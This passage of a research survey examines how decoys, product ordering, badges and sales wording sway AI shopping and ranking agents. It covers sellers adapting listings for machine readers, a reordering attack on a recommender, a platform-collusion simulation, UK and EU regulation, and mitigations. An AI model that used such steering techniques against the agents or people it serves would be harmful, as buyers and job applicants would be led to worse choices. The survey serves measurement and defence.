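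The last cue in the table, which Filandrianos and colleagues call a "decoy effect", was a claim in the product description that similarly priced products had fewer features. They never added a decoy option, so the mixed results show how models respond to that claim and are not evidence for or against an attraction effect.

The finding on scarcity conflicts with the price-equivalent audit, in which a low-stock notice slightly helped otherwise equal headphones, though the two studies used different models and wording. The direction of the effect also varies within *Bias Beware*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before answering, a scarcity notice made it recommend five of the ten books about 21 percentage points more often.

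Advertising a discount without changing the price raised the recommendation rate more than halving the price, which raised it by at most 19 points. The paper treats this as a superficial cue overriding value, but the product list suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. The more expensive coffee machines almost always have higher ratings, and the paper's two sample answers rank the machines exactly by rating. If a model recommends the best-rated machines when the user has not mentioned a budget, a lower price should have little effect.

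In a test with real product pages for laptops and dog toys from Amazon, the cues affected fewer products, and the changes were smaller. Real descriptions are longer and already full of sales language, so one more claim has less influence. Still, a popularity claim raised how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended three of the laptops, from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%. In preliminary trials, when the shopper's request set a price limit, the models mostly sorted the products by price, which left less room for wording to affect the recommendations.

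### Are sellers already writing for machines?

The seller agent in ACES, which gained sales by rewriting titles, also worked in a mock shop. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for evidence of such changes in more than six million listings on Etsy, a real marketplace for independent sellers that gets a large share of its referral traffic from ChatGPT. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

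They used GPT-5 mini to decide whether to pick a listing, then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement from having the text is the listing's machine-usable information:

information in bits = log₂(probability of the actual decision with the text / probability without it)

If the smaller model gives the actual decision a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.8 with it, the text contains log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits.

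After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. The rise faded over the next year and resumed in late 2024, around the time ChatGPT became able to search live listings. The rise did not appear in a comparison set of regulated text, and the spread of AI-written descriptions doesn't explain it. A study found little or no change in how informative the listings were to human readers.

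This is good evidence that the listings changed in a way that affects machines, but not that the change helped sellers. More information makes the agent's decision easier to predict, even if that decision is to reject the product. After ChatGPT's release, but not before, listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, which Frey and Ethayarajh use as a rough measure of sales. However, more capable sellers may write clearer listings and also sell more for other reasons.

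The data do not show the sellers' intentions either. Some may have optimized their text for AI systems, and others may have copied successful competitors. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) does, though, cite a 2026 report that retailers are already changing their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. The Etsy measure covers one listing at a time, so it could not detect a decoy.

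### Extra listings and second applications

Companies already use decoys on human buyers, offering them options that nobody should choose. *Decoy offers and consumer choice*, a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, gives an example from August 2023, when the broadband provider Plusnet offered two packages at the same price that differed only in speed. The report also cites a 2020 study by Wu and Cosguner, which estimated that decoys raised an online diamond retailer's profit by 14.3%.

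The evidence for decoy effects in language models comes from experiments in which researchers chose all the options. In the hiring study, for example, an inferior candidate shifted the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A seller has much less control. It can list a worse version of its own product, but it cannot ensure that the shop's search returns both versions together with the competitor it wants to beat. The worse version might also replace the better one in a short list of results.

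An applicant who sends a second, weaker application as a decoy faces more obstacles. Valkanova and Yordanov used separate candidates as decoys and did not test two applications from one person. An employer's software may merge the two records, or a recruiter may notice and reject both. The applicant also doesn't control the order of the candidates, and some orders can reverse the decoy's effect. The tactic is worth guarding against, but nobody has demonstrated it in an actual hiring process.

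### A platform and sellers that learn by trial and error

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a simulation from January 2026, is the clearest attempt to combine these methods. Six sellers offer products of different quality to an AI agent that shops for consumers. A platform ranks the products, awards badges and decides whether to place a decoy. Sellers choose how heavily to promote their products in the description and how much to pay for a better rank. The platform and the sellers start with no strategy and learn which actions make money through 20,000 rounds of trial and error.

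The agent is not a language model. It is a conditional logit model with a fixed score for each product:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

Between two otherwise equal products, a bonus of *b* gives the favoured one a share of

exp(*b*) / (exp(*b*) + 1)

A decoy adds a bonus of 0.40, which raises the target's share from 50% to 1.49 / 2.49 = 60%. First place adds 0.40 for being first and 0.90 for being in the top three, for a total of 1.30 and a share of 3.67 / 4.67 = 79%.

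| Advantage over an otherwise equal product | Bonus | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| A decoy is present | 0.40 | 60% |
| First place against second | 0.40 | 60% |
| First place against fourth | 1.30 | 79% |
| A badge such as "Top Pick" | 1.20 | 77% |
| A "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | 41% |

The full 1.30 applies only against products outside the top three. The decoy's advantage also looks smaller when there are more products to choose from. Among six equal products, a bonus of 0.40 raises the target's share from 17% to 23%.

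The decoy value is an assumption calibrated to laboratory experiments with people, not a measurement from any market. The paper cites the study by Itzhak and colleagues as confirmation that language models show the effect. A gain of 10 percentage points is close to the average that Huber and colleagues found in students, but the results of Itzhak and colleagues varied too much between models for any single value to represent them. The simulation adds 0.40 to the target's score instead of adding a dominated product to the set, so it assumes the attraction effect and cannot test whether it occurs.

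The position bonus of 0.90 for the top three places has somewhat better support. It comes from ACES, where the top-row bonus was slightly larger for GPT-4.1 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The paper measures the outcome as consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When the platform ranked by quality and nobody tried to influence the agent, the average surplus was 0.303. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, fell by 27.0% when only the platform did, and fell by 37.1% when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined loss would have been 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. The remaining 19.7 percentage points come from the interaction between the platform and the sellers.

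Sellers' promotion helped consumers at first because better products earned more per sale, so their sellers could afford to promote them more. This changed when the platform sold the top places. In a further test, the sellers' learning still helped consumers when payments counted for up to two-thirds of the ranking, but it cut the surplus by 69% when the ranking depended on payments alone. The sellers and the platform don't need to communicate with each other or know about the agent's biases for this to happen. The paper argues that competition law would struggle with the result because enforcers usually need evidence of coordination.

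When each bias was switched on alone, position reduced the surplus by 29.4% and badges reduced it by 22.1%, while decoys barely changed it (a gain of 0.7%). This ranking depends on the assumed bonuses, so it cannot show that decoys are harmless to real buyers.

The losses also depend on how weakly the agent responds to quality and price. Before any bonuses, the best product scores −0.012 and the worst −0.066, so the agent would choose the best over the worst only 51% of the time, although the best gives consumers a surplus of 0.41 and the worst a loss of 0.12. Such an agent depends on the platform to put good products first. Real agents do better, since most of the newer models in ACES nearly always identified a cheaper product.

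The paper repeated the simulation with three times the weight on quality and all the biases set equal, which reduced the interaction from 19.7 points to 10.6. Even with that weight and no bonuses, the agent would choose the best product over the worst only 57% of the time. The simulation gives good reason to think that paid ranking can turn harmless promotion into a problem, but its percentages are not forecasts for markets with current shopping agents.

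### When the assistant's shortlist sways the person

Even an assistant that ranks products perfectly, without the model biases described so far, can lead a person to a worse choice, because the person chooses from its shortlist. Guo and colleagues analyse this in a mathematical model of a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform sells two of them, and the third is available elsewhere.

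Without AI, shoppers compare the platform's two products and give too much weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out. An assistant can find all three products and shows each shopper the two that suit them best, but the shopper still compares those two in the same distorted way. An agent selects the best product itself, and the shopper only approves the purchase.

To see what can go wrong, suppose one shopper values coffee machine A at $300, B at $240 and C at $100. Suppose also that shoppers give full weight to the attribute with the larger ratio between the two products and half weight to the other.

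| | Without AI | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Products compared | A at $150, C at $60 | A at $140, B at $100 |
| Ratio of quality | 300 / 100 = 3.0 | 300 / 240 = 1.25 |
| Ratio of price | 150 / 60 = 2.5 | 140 / 100 = 1.4 |
| What stands out | Quality | Price |
| Perceived value | A: 300 − 75 = 225; C: 100 − 30 = 70 | A: 150 − 140 = 10; B: 120 − 100 = 20 |
| Choice | A | B |
| Actual gain (worth − price) | $150 | $140 |

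The assistant has correctly recommended A and B, which are the best two products for this shopper even if C now costs only $50. A has also become $10 cheaper. But A looks expensive next to B, so the shopper switches to B, saving $50 compared with the original purchase but losing $60 of quality. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. In their model, some shoppers lose out this way, although shoppers as a group gain.

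The example shows a context effect in the broader sense that a shopper's view of A depends on the product beside it. B is not a decoy, because it is cheaper than A and the shopper buys it. Guo and colleagues repeat an old retail story about the same kind of context effect, in which sales of Williams-Sonoma's existing bread maker increased after the company introduced a larger and more expensive one.

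The assistant's shortlists can also raise the prices of A and B when the platform sells both. Some shoppers see B next to A and others see it next to C, but B's seller has to charge everyone the same price. Cutting that price to win the second group would reduce income from the first, so the seller may keep the price high and give up on the second group.

In the model, the platform's preferred arrangement with AI is to sell A and B and let an agent choose, which avoids the distorted comparison. Under some conditions, however, this leaves both the platform and shoppers worse off than the platform's best arrangement without AI.

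The model describes what could happen if people compare products in this way, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on people or assistants. The closest field evidence is the flight site experiment, where highlighting a dominated flight had no general effect. This result is a reason to doubt that any inferior item in a shortlist will sway its reader. However, the site also showed the full list of flights, while a chat assistant may show only its own selection.

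### How regulators treat decoys aimed at people

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed 21 ways of presenting choices in its *Online choice architecture discussion paper* (2022). It grouped decoys with choice overload and marked that category as "usually or always considered harmful" in the academic literature. It did not mark ranking this way, because the order of options can help or harm consumers depending on how a business sets it. The paper describes research and is not legal guidance.

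The CMA has nevertheless investigated paid placement. Its hotel booking and car hire cases covered complaints that sites ordered results by the commission they received without telling consumers. The companies promised changes, and the CMA made no finding that they had broken the law.

Which? tested decoys on 4,036 broadband customers, mostly in June 2024. Participants first chose between pairs of packages until they had settled on a speed. They then saw their preferred package again with the next faster one, which they had already turned down, and a decoy with a speed between the two. Some decoys cost as much as the faster package, which made them dominated options. Others, which Which? calls "close decoys", were £1 a month cheaper than the faster package but much slower.

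Which? found that 17% of choices went to the more expensive package that the participant had turned down. The analysis excluded people who had already chosen the fastest package and those who answered unusually fast or slowly. The share was 24% with three options and a dominated decoy, and 11% with five options and a close decoy. Switching would cost a household between £36 and £120 a year.

The 17% probably overstates the decoy's effect. Nobody made the second choice without a decoy, and some people change their answer when they choose again. The first answers were also somewhat unreliable, because participants favoured whichever pair of speeds came first. The difference between dominated and close decoys is better evidence, since every participant saw both kinds and the order varied.

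Which? considers adding dominated decoys to the list of practices that UK law always treats as unfair. Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce, but a company could avoid it by making the decoy £1 cheaper. A ban on close decoys would be hard to write, because a close decoy may be the best choice for some customers. Without a specific ban, enforcers have to rely on general rules against misleading or unprofessional conduct, and Which? expects those to be hard to apply to decoys.

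### Rules for AI buyers

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that a shopping agent could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less well. According to the report, UK consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, and using an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

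The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published the same day, makes businesses as responsible for their agents as for their employees, even if another company built the agent. In one of its examples, a price comparison service that uses an agent should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

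These duties would cover a platform whose own agent favours products in return for undisclosed payments. The guidance does not discuss a seller that steers an agent working for someone else. A decoy listing can be entirely accurate, and the shopper may never see it, so it is unclear whether the seller has misled anyone in the sense the existing rules require.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission announced its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty obligations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

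The legal scholar Christoph Busch had argued more than a year earlier that the act must explicitly cover agents that buy for their users, as reported in MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). He warned that without such rules, consumers could lack protection and businesses offering agents would face legal uncertainty. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal, including its ban on manipulative interface designs, but leave open whether it protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

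## Reducing the effects

Telling a model to avoid these effects does little. A warning about decoys made no significant difference on average in the hiring study, and most of the position effect on shopping pages remained after an instruction to ignore position. Other remedies change the input, how often the software queries the model, or how developers train it.

### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy for a position effect is to give the model the same options in every possible order and average its answers:

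averaged probability of *x* = (1 / *n*!) × sum of P(*x*) over all *n*! orders

Averaging a model's recommendations over every possible order of the options gives a result that can't depend on the order in which they were originally listed. This takes 6 prompts for three options but 40,320 for eight, which is far too many for one purchase. Rotation needs fewer prompts. The software repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list, so eight prompts put each of eight options in each position once.

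Rotations still preserve most of the original order. A kettle that starts directly ahead of a cheaper rival stays directly ahead of it in seven of the eight rotations. Eight options can form 5,040 different cycles, and each could give a slightly different average. Choosing the starting order at random at least prevents a seller or platform from exploiting these differences.

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023 on four-option exam questions. Rotating the options reduced the variation in accuracy between letters by an average of 8.7 points and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. For GPT-3.5, the variation fell from 5.5 to 1.1 points and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.8%, but this took four times as much computation.

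Averaging over product orders cannot help if the model ignores the content. If a model always picks the first of eight products, each product is picked once across the eight rotations, and the result is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always picked the first of two products, so averaging its choices over both orders would give close to a tie.

For longer lists, Hou and colleagues proposed shuffling the candidates several times and combining the resulting rankings. With three candidates, first place earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1. Each candidate's total across all the shuffles determines its final rank. The error from order shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of shuffles, so nine shuffles cut it to about a third.

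### Correcting for a known preference

If a model's preferences for letters or places are stable, software can measure them once and correct for them afterwards. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed for option labels, assumes that two factors determine each letter's probability:

observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option it labels

PriDe takes a small sample of questions, for instance 5%, and runs each one with its options in every rotation, so every option appears once under every letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. The options contribute the same amount to every letter's average, so the remaining differences are the letter preferences. For each remaining question, PriDe runs the prompt once, divides each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and rescales the results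 to sum to 1.

Suppose the preferences for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 on a new question. Dividing each probability by the matching preference gives 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00, or 29%, 38% and 33% after rescaling, so the choice moves from A to B. The correction does not change a confident answer. If the model had given A 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, A would still have 81%.

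With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 times as many prompts as asking each question once. In this setting, it reduced GPT-3.5's variation between letters from 5.5 to 2.8 points, about 60% of the reduction from full rotation. The experiment took more computation than the prompt count suggests, because GPT-3.5 did not return probabilities and Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers per prompt. Preferences estimated on one school subject could also be used to correct answers in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects differed a lot.

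Because option A always comes first in a standard question, PriDe corrects for letter and position together. The same arithmetic could correct for position on a shopping page, but a shop would need to repeat the measurement often because a model's position preferences can change within weeks, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did.

*Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces STELLA, a method that corrects the model's picks instead of its probabilities. STELLA first gives the model test lists in which the right item is known from the user's history. It moves that item through every position and records which position the model picks each time. These records show how reliable a pick from each position is.

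Suppose a model choosing among three items picks the first one listed 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If all three items start with equal chances of being right, picking the first raises its probability only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 44%. If the model picks the third item 30% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, picking the third raises its probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 60%. STELLA shuffles the list, asks again and updates the probabilities up to ten times, then uses the results with the least uncertainty.

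In tests of GPT-3.5 on books, films, music and news, STELLA found the right item for 27–32% of users, compared with an average of 25–29% for single answers. The paper reports an improvement of over 15% on all four datasets, but its figures show gains of 5% to 20% over the average single answer. Each dataset had only 200 users, so a gain of three percentage points is about six people.

### Picking one option at a time

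Bito and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, called ranking via iterative selection (RISE). The software asks the model for the best candidate, puts it at the top of the ranking and deletes it from the list. It then asks for the best remaining candidate, and repeats this until none are left. The table compares RISE with a single prompt on Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement is Kendall's tau between the rankings the model produces from a list and from the same list in reverse order. Accuracy is the share of the user's three favourite items that reached the top five.

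| List | Agreement, one prompt | Agreement, RISE | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 films | 0.67 | 0.75 | 72% | 76% |
| 20 films | 0.55 | 0.72 | 55% | 63% |
| 30 films | 0.47 | 0.69 | 43% | 50% |
| 10 books | 0.55 | 0.65 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 books | 0.48 | 0.64 | 62% | 56% |
| 30 books | 0.47 | 0.65 | 53% | 44% |

RISE made the rankings more consistent in every case, especially for longer lists. It improved accuracy for films but reduced it by 6 to 9 points for books, which the paper does not explain. Asking for several items at a time uses fewer prompts but makes the rankings somewhat less consistent. For 20 films, agreement was 0.72 with one item per prompt, 0.68 with three and 0.61 with five.

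Bito and colleagues (2026) compared the remedies on lists of 25 films or books, using three small open models. Their version of iterative selection also reshuffles the remaining candidates before each pick. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Prompts per list | Agreement between orders | Change in how often a right item reaches the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.58 to 0.70 | – |
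| Three shuffles, combined | 3 | 0.72 to 0.80 | −0.8 to +1.6 points |
| STELLA, adapted to rankings | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06 to 0.12 | +0.6 to +7.0 points |
| Iterative selection | 25 | 0.76 to 0.83 | −0.7 to +0.7 points |

STELLA put a correct item in the top five most often, but its rankings from different input orders were almost unrelated, probably because it updates only on the model's first pick, which provides little information about the rest of the ranking. It would suit an assistant that names a few products better than one that ranks a whole list of job applicants. Its calibration can also take up to 18,750 prompts (150 test lists, 25 places and five repeats) before the first real recommendation.

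Three shuffles achieved much of the consistency of iterative selection with about an eighth as many prompts. Shuffled prompts can also run at the same time, while each pick has to wait for the previous one. The comparison doesn't show whether 25 shuffles would do as well as 25 picks.

### Training a model to ignore order

Developers with access to a model's weights can reduce the effect of order during training. *Ranked by Position* tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with an attack in which someone tries 50 orders of a list of 25 films and keeps the one that makes the model rank a chosen film highest. The user had shown no sign of interest in the chosen film. In 12.0% of cases, the attack moved a film whose average rank was outside the top five into the top five.

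Training the model on shuffled lists reduced the rate only slightly, to 11.7%. Adding a training penalty for any difference between the model's scores for the same list in two different orders was far more effective. It cut the success rate to 0.7% for films, from 48.0% to 6.7% for books, and from 29.7% to 4.7% for fashion.

A redesigned network that gives all candidates the same position numbers and restricts how they attend to one another completely stopped the attack on films, but its ranking accuracy (NDCG) was 0.784, compared with 0.829 for the ordinary model. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes a training method that gives less weight to common moves from one input position to one output position and rotates the passages so that relevant ones appear in every part of the list. Companies that access a model only through an online service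 usually cannot make such changes.

### Why a decoy survives averaging

Suppose a model chooses the target 70% of the time when it is listed first and 30% when it is listed second. With a decoy added, it chooses the target 80%, 60% and 40% of the time when the target is listed first, second and third. Averaged over all orders, the target's share is 50% without the decoy and 60% with it. Averaging removes the position effect but not the ten-point increase from the decoy, because the decoy is present in every order.

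Averaging over option orders does not remove the decoy effect. The gains that Valkanova and Yordanov reported in their hiring study were already averages over all six orders. Corrections such as PriDe and STELLA have the same limitation, since they adjust for option letters and positions. Iterative selection does not help either, because the decoy is still in the list when the model makes its first pick.

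### Removing dominated options

Software can stop a dominated decoy from influencing the choice by deleting it before the model sees the list. It compares the options in pairs and removes any option that another dominates. When the attributes are numbers, this takes negligible computation, since twenty products make only 190 pairs.

No published experiment seems to have tested such a filter with a language model. Rajput and colleagues list dominated options as a subject for future work on Jev. A perfect filter would remove the attraction effect in the hiring study, because it would turn the three-candidate prompt into the two-candidate one. Experiments would still need to measure how many mistakes a filter makes on real listings.

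The filter does not reduce a compromise effect, because the added option is not dominated. In the nursing example, the extreme candidate stays in the list and puts the target in the middle. Deleting that candidate would remove someone an employer might prefer. A seller can also avoid the filter by making the decoy slightly cheaper than the target, as with the close decoys Which? tested on broadband customers.

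A filter needs to remove unavailable options before it checks for dominance. The phantom candidate in the hiring study had 4 and 7 years of experience but no work permit, so this person dominates the target when only experience is compared. A filter that checked for dominance first would delete the target and keep a candidate nobody can hire.

Real products have many attributes, and sellers describe most of them in prose. The software needs a model to turn descriptions into values before it can compare a "lightweight" suitcase with a "compact" one. The model can make errors, and a listing may omit an attribute. Strict dominance is also rare when there are many attributes. If attributes were independent and had no ties, a given product would have a 1/2 chance of being better than another on each one, so its chance of dominating the other would be 1/4 with two attributes but only about 1 in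 1,000 with ten. A filter that checks all ten would delete almost nothing, while one that checks only price and rating would delete more, including products that some buyers want for their colour or size.

### Scoring each option separately

Scoring each option on its own addresses all three effects. Rajput and colleagues tested this on Jev by replacing the single choice with a yes/no question for each category. With these questions, adding categories shifted the log ratio of two options' scores by at most 0.02, compared with 0.20 to 0.52 with the single choice.

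Asking separate questions made Jev pick the right category 8.7 percentage points less often, and with 128 categories its accuracy was 69.3% instead of 84.9%. In *Ranked by Position*, scoring films one at a time reduced NDCG from 0.829 to 0.763. Rajput and colleagues therefore recommend the list format for picking an answer and separate questions for scores that must be comparable between lists.

The loss could be larger or smaller for shopping. A bank customer's message has one right category whatever the alternatives are, but it is hard to judge whether $130 headphones are good value without knowing what else $130 buys. Stating the usual range of prices and ratings in every prompt would provide some of that information without letting any one product influence the scores.

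### More reasoning

Longer reasoning before an answer is the easiest remedy, since many models have a setting for it. In the grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, high reasoning weakened the influence of preselected products on average but strengthened that of a social message. Some models changed much more than the average. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no more than chance. GPT-5.4 mini followed the social message 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

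The setting did improve the models' reasoning, raising their accuracy at counting letters in words from 80.3% to 99.3% in a preliminary test. The agents gave the social message more weight after thinking about it. That may not be a mistake, because the message described a product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, which is useful to an agent whose user has stated no preference. A preselected box gives much less information, so on this reading, reasoning helped the agents discount the less informative cue and use the more informative one. The experiment does not show whether reasoning would strengthen or weaken the effect of a decoy.

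In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, an MIT study, Cherep et al. (2026) gave leading models a decision task designed for people, with defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges that a theory of human choice identified as optimal. The models responded to these far more than people did, which improved their payoffs in some cases and worsened them in others. Neither step-by-step prompting nor examples of human choices reliably solved the problem. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used substantial computation.

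A model that matched human sensitivity would still show an attraction effect, because people show one too. Sun and colleagues also found that reasoning does not reliably make models respond more like people to purchase cues.

### When the model advises a person

People might use an assistant to protect themselves from decoys. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research consultancy, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a choice of magazine subscriptions based on a famous textbook example. Online access cost $59, and print plus online access cost $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, print alone for $125.

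One group had no assistant. A second could click to consult one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth also had to consult a version that BIT had instructed to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers. BIT measured the decoy effect as how much the share choosing the cheap subscription fell. The shares below are its regression estimates.

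| Advice | Cheap option, no decoy | Cheap option, with decoy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% | 9.9 |
| Optional | 83% | 65% | 17.6* |
| Required | 85% | 55% | 29.9** |
| Required, questions only | 81% | 64% | 16.8 |

*Differs from the group without advice at the 5% level. **Differs at the 1% level.

BIT had expected advice to shrink the effect, but requiring people to get advice tripled it. BIT's tests of the assistant suggest why. With three options, the assistant correctly explained that the print-only offer pushes people towards the $125 bundle, but then called the bundle the most logical choice because it beats print alone. The decoy is meant to prompt this comparison, which resembles the kind of justification Simonson thought people look for. With two options, the assistant sometimes dismissed the bundle's price as a trick called anchoring, which pushed people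 towards the cheap subscription. That shift accounts for about a third of the increase.

The measure is flawed because the cheap option's share can fall without the target gaining. BIT found that the decoy did not increase the share choosing the bundle in the group without advice, so this group showed no attraction effect in the usual sense. About ten percent of them must have chosen print alone. In the group with required advice, the target probably did gain, because the assistant praised the bundle, but the regression does not separate the target from the decoy.

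Many participants also gave up when they had to use the assistant, whose answers took up to ten seconds to appear. The completion rate was 94% without the assistant, 83% when it was optional, 70% when it was required and 65% for the version that asked questions. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, the differences could shrink substantially or reverse.

The same assistant reduced other biases. Among people who received no advice, the share who kept a hotel room over a better free one was 29 percentage points higher when they had already paid $300 for it instead of $30. When advice was required, the difference was 16 points. Gemini's reasoning about sunk costs led to a clear recommendation, but in the decoy task it recognized the decoy and then recommended the option the decoy favoured. When participants later chose a gym membership without the assistant,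 the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups.
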